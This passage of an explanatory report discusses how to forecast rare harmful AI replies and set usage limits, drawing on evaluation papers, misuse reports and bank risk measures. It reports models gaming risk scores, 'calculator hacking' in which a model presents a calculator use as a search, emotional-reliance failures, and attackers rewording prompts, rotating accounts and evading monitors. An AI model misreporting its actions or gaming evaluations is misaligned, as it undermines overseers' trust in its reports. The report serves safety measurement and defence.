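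Training the grid agent only to perform better improved the forecast just as much. On real toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

If a model's worst failures were easy to predict, companies could set limits with smaller safety margins. But the largest model in these experiments had only 8 billion parameters, and the training requires a large set of inputs that already includes the rare kinds. A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a harder version of the password task. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the trained one never did.

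### Estimating the chance of a rare reply

Jones and colleagues' method needs an elicitation probability for every test prompt, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing a single reply can miss. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. One of the Llama models answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

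Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. This Llama model at first gave harmful replies to fewer requests than a Qwen model, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more requests. A company that chose between the two based on a handful of replies could easily pick the one that fails on more requests at scale.

To measure small probabilities with less computation, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. They sampled replies from a different distribution in which the event is common, then weighted each result to correct for the change. The weight is the reply's probability under the real model divided by its probability under the sampling distribution.

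Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. A set of 500 ordinary samples then has a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies. Now suppose the other distribution produces harmful replies half the time, and each is 5,000 times as likely as under the real model. About 250 of 500 samples from it will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. In practice the weights vary, and the estimate can be poor if the two distributions favour different kinds of harmful reply.

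The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so it can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors of commercial models can't use it.

Rewording a request often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the probability was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings, none of which was designed to get around the model's safeguards. The probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk users will encounter. Using many wordings worked better, and from estimates for 30% of the reworded requests, the researchers could predict the worst-case risk on the remaining 70% fairly well.

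Someone setting a message limit can use the probability of a harmful reply to each message to estimate how quickly the risk adds up. If a request has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 1% after ten tries and 63% after 1,000. This increase matters most if people deliberately keep trying.

### Reaching rare events in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common ones. The researchers start with random prompts and keep the 10% with the most extreme replies. They then generate variations of those prompts, discard any whose replies are less extreme than the cutoff for that 10%, and again keep the top 10%. Multiplying the shares from each stage gives the estimated probability of the final event.

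For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the event was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A tenth of the replies to the first set of prompts passed 878 tokens, a tenth of those to the second set passed 1,719, a tenth of those to the third passed 8,118, and about a third of those to the last set reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimated probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate used 3,700 replies, and the same number of ordinary samples would have produced only one or two that long.

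The method requires no access to a model beyond sending prompts and reading replies, so a regulator could use it on a commercial model. Very long replies use a lot of computing power, so the results are also relevant to capacity limits. The method works well for reply length but not for a harm that appears suddenly, because it needs a measure of severity with intermediate steps.

Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment, because their prompts were strings of tokens produced by a random process, not messages from users. Using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. One Nvidia model produced over-long replies to 54.5% of prompts from one source and 0.9% from another. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but multiplying them by a company's daily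 traffic would not reliably predict the number of failures.

The researchers also compared the method with ordinary sampling in only four cases. The results agreed well, but the method's accuracy for much rarer events remains uncertain.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers tested a new model on real conversations instead of artificial prompts. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply, which another model then judged. After the release, they applied the same test to real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts had been.

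OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median forecast error was 1.5-fold, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the true rate would typically be about 7 or 15. This is far more precise than the extrapolations above, mainly because the researchers could count failures directly.

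Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalised them after the model's release but before looking at the results.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Actual rate | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
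| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

These rates count bad replies from the model, while OpenAI's October 2025 figures counted signs of distress in users, so these rates are closer to what someone needs to set a harm limit. They cover only the slower "Thinking" versions of the models and leave out business accounts and users who don't share their data, among others.

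The largest miss was a forecast 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI's summary says the largest errors can be roughly ten times the usual ones. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between their test setup and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect setup, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

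The forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. They were closer to the true rate than the old rates were for 11 of the 20 behaviours. They did better on large changes, which matter more, beating the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half. One of the exceptions was emotional reliance, which more than doubled when the forecast was for a slight fall.

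The bigger problem for rare harms is that, according to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, such a behaviour could occur almost 5,000 times a day without being measurable in advance. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest combining their method with importance sampling, which means deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards.

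Outside auditors without access to a company's logs can replay public conversations instead, though the estimates are less accurate. When the researchers used WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. A regulator could still get a rough idea of which behaviours are common.

### From single replies to a usage limit

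Most of these methods score one reply at a time, while a usage limit applies to sessions, days or agent runs. A forecast for single replies can't justify a session cap, because it doesn't account for any change in risk as the conversation gets longer.

Long conversations can also be the kind of missing input that Schwarzer and Niekum describe. If a test contains only short prompts and the model's safeguards weaken after 100 turns, extrapolating from the riskiest short prompts may give a forecast that is far too low.

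OpenAI's method is the most promising for session caps because it already includes replies from late in conversations. If it sampled turns at random from the running example, about one reply in ten would come after turn 50, although only 0.8% of sessions get that far. Sorting the results by turn number would give an estimate of a model's risk curve before its release. Moore and colleagues' replay experiment did something similar, but with conversations chosen because they had gone wrong.

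Testing whether bad replies are more common late in long conversations would require a sample designed for it. With 700,000 random replies and a constant rate of 3.7 bad replies per 100,000 (GPT-5.4's actual rate for self-harm), only about three of the bad replies would come after turn 50. If late replies were twice as risky, there would be about five, too small a difference to detect. Drawing half the sample from after turn 50 would then give about 26 bad late replies against 13 early ones, which is barely enough to detect. Even then, the old model would have written the earlier replies in each conversation, and the user would have been responding to those. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but that result was for overall rates, not for very long sessions.

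The expected number of failures is the most useful forecast for setting a limit on total messages. In the straight-line example, cutting queries from a billion to 500 million would halve the expected failures from 30 to 15, provided the limit removed risky and safe prompts in equal proportion. The worst-query risk would fall only from about 9% to 7%. It is a good measure of how severe the model's worst weakness is, but it changes too little with usage to help in choosing a quota.

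Agents are a partial exception to the single-reply problem, because one agent turn can include hundreds of actions. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 120,000 records of coding agents working inside OpenAI. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the harms they wanted to forecast, so they had another model simulate how the agent's tools would respond. When the simulator had enough information about the original work, a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance. Before releasing a model, a company could use simulated runs to record how far into a run each failure happens and to compare limits of, say, 50 and 200 actions.

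## Allowing for users who adapt to the limit

The estimates so far assume that people will keep using a service much as they have, but a usage limit gives some of them a reason to change. An adaptive user is anyone who changes their behaviour in response to a limit, with or without bad intent. For example, a fraudster may open more accounts, and a lonely person may start a new chat.

Social scientists have known about this problem for decades. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. The economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern estimated under one policy is a poor guide to the effects of another, because people decide differently when the policy changes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies the problem in machine learning. In its example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a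 school used it to decide admissions, parents could game the measure by buying books, without being dishonest or breaking any rule.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the result of a new rule into two parts. Applied to a usage limit, the split is

harm under the new limit = harm if people behaved as they do now + change in harm because they adapt

Old logs can provide an estimate of the first part but generally not of the second. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this field, treats deliberate attacks as another case of the same problem.

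### Repeated attempts

Adversarial users choose their prompts and can try again after a refusal. Suppose each attempt independently has a 0.001 chance of getting a harmful reply (its elicitation probability). Under a limit of 50 messages a day, a user who uses every message for an attempt has about a 5% chance of getting at least one harmful reply on the first day (50 attempts) and about a 99% chance within 100 days (5,000 attempts). The limit doesn't prevent the first success, but it delays it to day 20 on average.

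Real attempts aren't independent. If the model always refuses a certain wording, sending it 5,000 times achieves nothing. But a user who learns from refusals can succeed much more often than these figures suggest. For one request that Angell and colleagues reworded 25 times, sending the original wording 25 times would have about a 1 in 320,000 chance of succeeding, while sending each rewording once would have at least a 28% chance.

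Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent Claude over 12,000 requests to find out which approaches would make it reveal its internal reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab then built a larger campaign on the approaches that had worked, so the failure rate of the initial requests would have been a bad forecast for the campaign.

### The price of another account

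A per-account limit restricts each account, but total misuse also depends on how many accounts someone can afford. If an attacker uses every available message, then

expected harmful replies = (budget / price of an account) × daily limit × days until the account is banned × chance per attempt

Suppose an attacker has $1,000 and accounts cost $2 each. The limit is 50 messages a day, the company bans each account after ten days, and each message has a 0.001 chance of getting a harmful reply. The attacker can buy 500 accounts and send 500 messages from each, which yields 250 harmful replies on average. The table changes one of these invented numbers at a time.

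| Change | Expected harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| Halve the limit to 25 messages a day | 125 |
| Raise the price of an account to $20 | 25 |
| Ban accounts after one day | 25 |
| Cut the chance per attempt to 0.0001 | 25 |

Halving the limit helps, but it restricts every honest person who sends more than 25 messages a day. Faster bans and a safer model mostly avoid restricting these people. Identity checks can raise the price of an account, but they inconvenience users and exclude people who can't or won't show ID.

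A lower limit may also make attackers harder to find, because each account sends less and looks more ordinary. If halving the limit meant accounts lasted 20 days instead of ten, the attacker would get 250 harmful replies again.

### Whether large-scale misuse stands out

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is a standard technique, but Anthropic objects to companies doing it covertly with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI developers had conducted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. The average was much higher for one of them, Moonshot, which conducted 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, or at least 3,400 each.

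The September report has counts for several later campaigns. The last column divides exchanges evenly among accounts, so it is only a rough guide.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
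| Moonshot, over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

An account in the Alibaba campaign averaged one exchange every 100 seconds, day and night, so a daily quota could easily have caught it. But an account in the Moonshot campaign averaged six exchanges a day, far below even Bing Chat's first daily quota. The content could also look ordinary, because Moonshot was passing its own customers' requests on to Claude.

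The pattern across accounts often exposed such networks. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that looks harmless alone but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. Banning accounts one at a time didn't work well. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those it lost. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

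Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with these companies. The figures cover only campaigns it detected, and the ones it missed may well look more ordinary.

Fraud can look ordinary even when the total volume is high. Anthropic found a network of dating apps that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people while telling customers that everyone was human. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 customers in two weeks. That is an average of at most 94 messages per customer, or about seven a day, which would be normal for an honest companion app. The deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. A message limit would therefore have treated this business the same as an honest one of the same size.

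The speed of use stood out in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, peaking at several operations per second. The individual tasks looked legitimate, but the sustained activity eventually led to detection. A limit on the rate of requests might have slowed this attack considerably, but it would also have slowed honest programmers, some of whom run many agents at once.

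Other simple counts are poor guides to danger. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The espionage group used 30, a number comparable to that of many medium-risk attackers. A more lasting sign of high risk was the use of systems attackers had built to link the stages of an attack with little human input. The study counted techniques rather than messages, so it doesn't show that message volume is useless, but it is a reason to look at what an account is doing as well as how much.

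The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November 2026 of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attacks cost little largely because they combine freely available attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The agency described the activity as "noisy" and easy to detect, but said this might change if future tools were designed for stealth.

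That is encouraging for the organisations under attack, but the AI company may still not see the attack in its usage logs. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer faces no usage limit. If they buy resold access, the company sees the reseller's accounts, which may carry many unrelated customers' traffic. One person's heavy use can then be spread thinly over many accounts, so a per-account median or maximum may reveal very little about any one person's use.

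### People who start again or go elsewhere

Most people who work around a limit probably mean no harm. Someone who is distressed, or devoted to a chatbot character, may open a new chat because they still want to talk.

How much it matters that users adapt to the limit depends on why long sessions are risky. The table shows how much harm a 30-turn cap would prevent in the running example, depending on what people do when they reach it.

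| Response to the cap | Harm prevented if risk per turn is constant | Harm prevented if risk rises with each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Stop talking | 15% | 86% |
| Start afresh and talk for as long as before | 0% | 80% |
| Continue the old conversation in a new chat, with the same risk | 0% | 0% |

If risk rises only because the model becomes less reliable in a long context, a company needn't worry much about people opening new chats, since ten sessions of 30 turns carry about a tenth of the risk of one session of 300. But a memory feature may carry the problem into the new chat, or the user may do so by pasting in a saved message, as one person in Moore and colleagues' chat logs did. The risk may also come from the person's state of mind, which a new chat doesn't reset.

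Moving to another service is harder to measure. Suppose a cap reduces harmful sessions on one service from 100 a month to 40, but 50 of the other 60 now happen on another service. The company will see a 60% reduction when the total has fallen by only 10%. If the other service has weaker safeguards, the total could rise. A regulator can't tell from one company's logs whether a limit works, so it needs data from several services or from the users themselves.

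### A pile-up just below the limit

In Hardt and colleagues' model, people change their behaviour only when the gain outweighs the effort, and they make the easiest change that gets them the result they want. Under a usage limit, that often means stopping just short of it, which can produce a visible cluster in the data. Economists call this pattern bunching when they find it in incomes just below a tax threshold.

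Suppose the running example's service imposes a 15-minute break on anyone who goes past 30 turns. Based on past use, about 5,400 sessions in a million should end between turns 25 and 30, and 17,200 should continue beyond that. If the counts are now 9,400 and 13,200, users probably ended about 4,000 sessions early to avoid the break. A hard cap at 30 turns also produces a cluster of sessions at exactly 30, but an analyst should count those separately because the cap cut them off.

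The users in the pile-up are probably not the ones the company was most worried about. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models how people respond to a threshold and finds that when real improvement takes moderate effort, people far from the threshold find it too hard. Similarly, someone whose chats usually last 32 turns can easily finish in 30, but someone who usually talks for 300 would have to give up most of the conversation. In the running example, sessions of 30 to 35 turns produce only about 1% of the harm, even if risk rises with every turn. A large pile-up therefore doesn't show that the limit has prevented much harm.

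The heaviest users are more likely to reach the cap in several consecutive sessions in one evening. Linking sessions by account will show this, unless the person uses several accounts or services. A lack of sessions clustered near the limit is also weak evidence that nobody has adapted, since accounts that average six requests a day, like Moonshot's, would be far below almost any limit.

Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a limit secret is not a robust way to stop users from adapting to it, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) likewise assumes that people will try to adapt even without knowing the rule. Secrecy also stops honest users from planning their work around the limit.

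A limit can also look right only because of the data it produces. If sessions are cut off at 30 turns, the logs can't show whether a cap of 60 would have been better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a rule stable if it looks best on the data that result from using it. They compare stable rules to echo chambers and note that a different rule may do better. Repeatedly adjusting a rule to the latest data can lead to a stable rule, but not necessarily the best one. A company has to let some people reach 60 turns to find out what happens there, ideally in a trial.

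### Slowing attackers down

Limits still have some value against determined users, because extra accounts take money and effort, and a delay helps if the company uses it to find the attacker. Limits and detection each make the other more useful. If each message has a 0.001 chance of success, someone who sends 500 a day for ten days before being banned has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. With a limit of 50 a day, the chance is 39%. If the company also cuts the time to a ban from ten days to one, it falls to 5%.

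Stronger defences can make attackers give up on a particular model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but abandoned the attempt after safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another company's model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. These safeguards were in the model and were not usage limits, but a strict limit on one service could just as easily make attackers pay more or get less, and move some of the misuse elsewhere.

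### Planning for the usual mix or the worst user

A company can set a limit for the mix of users it observes or for the worst user it can plausibly expect. Planning for the observed mix means comparing the total expected harm with the total burden on users. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom ten are persistent attackers, and each attempt again has a 0.001 chance of producing a harmful reply. Cutting the limit from 500 messages a day to 50 would reduce the attackers' harmful replies from 5 a day to 0.5. If 2% of users send more than 50 messages a day, the lower limit restricts about 20,000 people, or roughly 4,400 for each harmful reply prevented per day. Restricting that many people would not be justified to prevent off-tone replies, but it might be to prevent help with a weapon.

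This approach is weak because the mix of users can change quickly. If 1,000 attackers arrive, the same limit prevents 450 harmful replies a day and restricts only about 44 people for each reply prevented. A company that had rejected the lower limit based on last month's data would now be making a serious mistake. Attackers are also likely to go where they have found a weakness, so their past share of users may poorly predict their future share.

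Planning for the worst plausible user avoids relying on that forecast, but it can be extremely restrictive. Suppose the company wants no single account to have more than a 5% chance of getting a harmful reply in a year. At a 0.001 chance per attempt, it could allow only 51 attempts a year, or about one message a week. To allow 50 messages a day, it would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about one in 360,000. For a severe harm, worst-case planning will usually require a safer model, because no tolerable message limit would be low enough on its own. The 5% cap also applies to each account separately, so it does not limit the total risk from a user with many accounts, and the worst plausible user may have thousands.

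Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on real spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a model of how hard it would be for spammers to change their behaviour. A classifier designed to withstand gaming beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and that model was inaccurate. Hybrids of the two classifiers often gave an excellent trade-off between accuracy and resistance to gaming. These results concern spam filters, so they don't show which usage limit is best, but they suggest that a company needn't choose one extreme.

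The natural hybrid is a strict usage limit for new or suspicious accounts and a looser one for accounts with a verified identity or a long, clean record. Anthropic says it can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail. With this approach, the burden falls on fewer users, but some of them will be honest newcomers, and attackers will have a reason to acquire trusted accounts.

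Verifying identity doesn't help with users in distress, who may be exactly who they claim to be, and neither does raising the price of an account. The worst plausible case here is someone who talks all night while getting worse. A cap strict enough to prevent this would interrupt many people who are fine, and might cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. For this group, a company would do better to intervene based on signs of trouble in the conversation, and to use its length mainly to decide when to look more closely.

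## Choosing the measure that should drive the limit

A company needs a measure of harm to keep low, whether it plans for its usual mix of users or the worst plausible mix. It can choose from several measures, and one can improve while another gets worse in the same month on the same service.

### High percentiles of use

A high percentile is the easiest tail measure to calculate. In the running example, solving (2/*x*)^1.5 = 0.01 gives a 99th percentile session length of 43 turns.

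The problem with the 99th percentile is that it doesn't depend on how long the sessions beyond it are. It is 43 turns with or without the 2,000-turn ceiling, but the longest 1% of sessions average about 110 turns with the ceiling and 129 without it.

A limit may also leave a percentile unchanged. Suppose the company stops every session at 50 turns, and the users it interrupts don't start another. The 99th percentile stays at 43 turns, although the average of the longest 1% falls from 110 to 49. If risk rises with each turn, this cap prevents 82% of the harm, but someone watching only the percentile would conclude that the cap had no effect.

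Setting the limit at the 99th percentile is circular because it interrupts 1% of sessions by definition, whether or not they are dangerous. If every session doubled in length, the limit would also double, from 43 to 86 turns, even though the 86th turn would be no safer than before. Claude Code's 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in a few months, and a limit tied to it would have nearly doubled too.

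Percentiles of harm are even less useful than percentiles of use. In the hypothetical month from the section on counting, 166 of a million sessions were harmful, so the 99.9th percentile of harm per session is zero. It would also be zero if 10 or 900 of them had been harmful.

### Rates and counts

The number of harmful sessions per million sessions is useful for comparing two versions of a model, or two services of different sizes. But adding harmless sessions lowers it.

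Suppose a million light sessions join the original million, none of them harmful or longer than 4 turns.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile of session length | 43 turns | 27 turns |
| Average of the longest 1% of sessions | 110 turns | 72 turns |
| Harmful sessions per million | 166 | 83 |
| Harmful sessions per week | 38 | 38 |
| Share of harm that occurs after turn 64 | 43% | 43% |

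The first three measures improve a lot even though nobody is safer. The average of the longest 1% falls because 1% of two million sessions is 20,000, so the average now includes 10,000 shorter sessions.

In practice, the newcomers would add some harms. If they average 3 turns each, they add 30 at the invented month's rate of one harm per 100,000 early turns. The overall rate still falls from 166 to 98 per million, even though the number of harms rises from 166 to 196.

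The number of people harmed per week avoids this problem. It counts each person only once, however many harmful sessions they had that week, so here it is at most 38. This keeps one person's five harmful sessions from being mistaken for harm to five people, but it also hides the repeated harm.

The count of people harmed can mislead when services differ in size. A service with ten times as many users as another and half the rate of harm will harm five times as many people. A regulator that judged companies only by the count would be hardest on the safer service and might drive its users to the more harmful one. This matters much less for a company comparing limits on its own service.

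### Harm after the limit

To judge a session cap at turn *L*, a company also needs to know the share of harmful sessions in which the first harm comes after turn *L*.

The share of harm that comes after turn *L* is smaller than the share in sessions that go past turn *L*, because some of the harm in those sessions happens earlier, where a cap at *L* can't prevent it. In the running example, sessions over 50 turns produce 17% of the harm if risk per turn is constant and 87% if it rises. The share that comes after turn 50 is 11% with constant risk and 82% with rising risk. If the harm depends on a dangerous request in the first message, the share after turn 50 is zero.

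A cap can prevent a large share of a service's harms but still prevent only a small number. For example, a 50-turn cap could prevent about 16 of 20 monthly harms on a service where risk rises with each turn, and about 210 of 2,000 on a service where risk is constant. Both figures are maximums because they assume that users stop when they reach the cap.

### How banks moved to expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average outcome in a stated share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of all cases. The 110 turns above is therefore the expected shortfall of session length for the longest 1% of sessions. For a Pareto tail with no ceiling and a tail index α above 1, expected shortfall equals the percentile multiplied by α/(α − 1). If α is 1.5 and the percentile is 43 turns, the expected shortfall is 43 × 3, or 129 turns.

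Bank regulators chose this measure after years of using a percentile. Banks have to hold capital against trading losses, and under rules dating from 1996 they could calculate it from their value at risk. A 99% value at risk of $10 million means that losses should exceed $10 million in only 1% of periods. Large trading losses in the 2008 financial crisis exposed the weakness of the rules, as the Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) recounts. (The committee sets international standards for bank supervision.)

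The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) argued that value at risk fails to capture tail risk and that the old capital calculation encouraged banks to take on more of it. A bank could make its worst 1% of outcomes far worse without raising its value at risk or its capital requirement. Similarly, an AI company that had to report only its 99th percentile of session length would have little reason to worry about what happens at turn 500. The Basel Committee (2016) adopted expected shortfall in the final standard.

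There was also a theoretical case against value at risk. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have:

- Combining two risks should never give a total above the sum of the two.
- Doubling a position should double its risk.
- A position that always does at least as badly as another should count as at least as risky.
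- Adding a sum of cash should reduce the risk by that sum.

Value at risk lacks the first property. Suppose an AI agent has a 0.8% chance of losing its owner $1 million in a month and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% value at risk is zero, because a loss happens in less than 1% of months. Two such agents that fail independently have a 1.6% chance of at least one loss, so their joint value at risk is $1 million. A company could therefore remove the risk from its figures by reporting each agent separately. The expected shortfall for the worst 1% of months is $800,000 for each agent and about $1 million for the pair, which is less than the sum of the two individual figures.

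How much this matters in practice is disputed. *Subadditivity re–examined* finds that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. This defence is reasonable for ordinary trading losses but weaker for serious AI harms because, as with the two agents, large losses are too rare to show up at the chosen percentile.

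### Choosing the level and the period

The Basel Committee lowered the level from 99% to 97.5% when it changed the measure. It expected the new level to capture a broadly similar amount of risk as before, with results that were more stable and often less sensitive to outliers.

How close the two measures are depends on the tail. On the thin-tailed service from the first section, the 99th percentile and the 97.5% expected shortfall of session length are both about 20 turns. In the running example, they are 43 and 63 turns. If a regulator made the same switch for AI usage, the figure would barely change for the first service but would rise by almost half for the second.

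The committee also wanted banks to calculate expected shortfall for a period of severe stress, because figures based on calm markets had left them with too little capital. Banks rarely have long records for every risk, so the proposal let them find the worst 12 months using a smaller set of risks with longer histories. They would then multiply the expected shortfall for that set in those months by the ratio of today's expected shortfall for all risks to today's expected shortfall for the smaller set.

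An AI company could do something similar. Suppose its best classifier is three months old and finds 166 harmful sessions per million, but for three years the company has counted how often its chatbot displays a helpline number. The helpline number now appears in 30 sessions per 100,000, and in the worst year it appeared in 60. The estimate for another year that bad is 60 × 166/30, or 332 harmful sessions per million. This assumes that the two measures rise and fall together, which the company should check.

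### Objections to expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than a percentile. With a random sample of 10,000 sessions from the running example, the estimate of the 99th percentile would usually be within about 6 turns of the true value, while the average of the longest 1% could be off by about 30. If one of the hundred longest sessions in the sample had run for 2,000 turns instead of 43, that average would rise by about 20 turns.

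Expected shortfall is also harder to check afterwards than value at risk. A bank's losses should exceed a correct 99% value at risk on two or three of about 250 trading days a year, so a supervisor can count the days. Checking a 97.5% expected shortfall means judging the average size of the losses on about six days. The Basel Committee still requires banks to test their bank-wide models against 99% value at risk, even though its capital rules use 97.5% expected shortfall.

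And when the mean loss is infinite, as it may be for some cyber losses, expected shortfall is infinite too.

Banks also have less practical experience with the new measure than its age suggests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) notes that very few banks worldwide have adopted internal models for market risk under the new rules. Canada and Japan have implemented the rules, and the EU is due to apply them from January 2027, with three years of temporary relief. The UK expects to apply the internal-model rules from 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026 without a clear start date.

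The most important objection to using expected shortfall for usage limits is that it often adds no information beyond the rate of harmful sessions. If each session is either harmful or not, and only 166 in a million are harmful, all the harmful ones fall within the worst 2.5%. The 97.5% expected shortfall is then just the average harm per session multiplied by 40, so a company could report the rate instead.

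Expected shortfall becomes useful when harms come in clusters. Suppose that in one month out of 50, a faulty update raises the number of harms from about 166 to about 1,660. The 97.5th percentile is about 200 harms, which looks like a slightly unlucky normal month. Expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of months, is about 1,370. No company has enough months of data to estimate expected shortfall directly, so a company would have to assume how often faulty updates happen and how bad they are.

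### Catastrophes that haven't happened yet

For an event that would harm many people at once, a company may care most about whether it happens at all. The company can calculate the probability of at least one such event with the aggregate risk formula from the section on forecasting, using sessions instead of queries. If each of the 12 million sessions a year in the running example independently has a one-in-100-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 11% a year.

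The probability of at least one catastrophe in a year is less informative when catastrophes are common. It is 99.3% with five expected catastrophes a year and almost 100% with 50, so a company that cut the expected number from 50 to five would see a probability that was barely lower. The measure also depends on how a catastrophe is defined. If the definition is "more than 50 deaths", the measure is an exceedance probability and doesn't distinguish 51 deaths from 50,000. Stating the probability for several levels of severity helps show that difference.

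A record with no catastrophes is only weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, one year without a catastrophe is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to three a year. At three a year, the chance of at least one next year would be 95%. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that the chance is below 1% a year.

Other industries also set targets for events too rare to observe. Under aviation guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reached that figure by taking a target of one per ten million flight hours for all such failures and dividing it among an assumed 100 failure conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

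These are rates, so the number of events still depends on exposure. If 400 reactors exactly met the nuclear benchmark, there would be one core-damage accident every 25 years on average. An AI company that adopts a target per million sessions should likewise calculate how many events the target would allow at the service's expected size. If the company is worried about several kinds of catastrophe, it also has to divide that total among them, as in aviation.

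Engineers can support such low failure rates because they can test parts separately. If two independent systems each fail once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This argument is much harder to make for a chatbot. A manipulative prompt that gets past the model's own safeguards may also get past a second model that monitors the first, so multiplying their failure rates could make the system look far safer than it is.

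Bank regulation has a more realistic approach for risks with too little data. Under the Basel Committee proposal, banks would leave such risks out of the expected-shortfall model and hold extra capital for each, based on a stress scenario. An AI company could similarly describe how a catastrophe would unfold, estimate the probability of each step, and show which steps a usage limit would make harder. The estimate would be rough, but people could examine and dispute its assumptions.

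### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound can replace any of these estimates. If reviewers find two harmful sessions in a random sample of 10,000, the best estimate is 200 per million, but the 95% upper bound is 630 per million. If they find 166 in a sample of a million, the upper bound is 189 per million.

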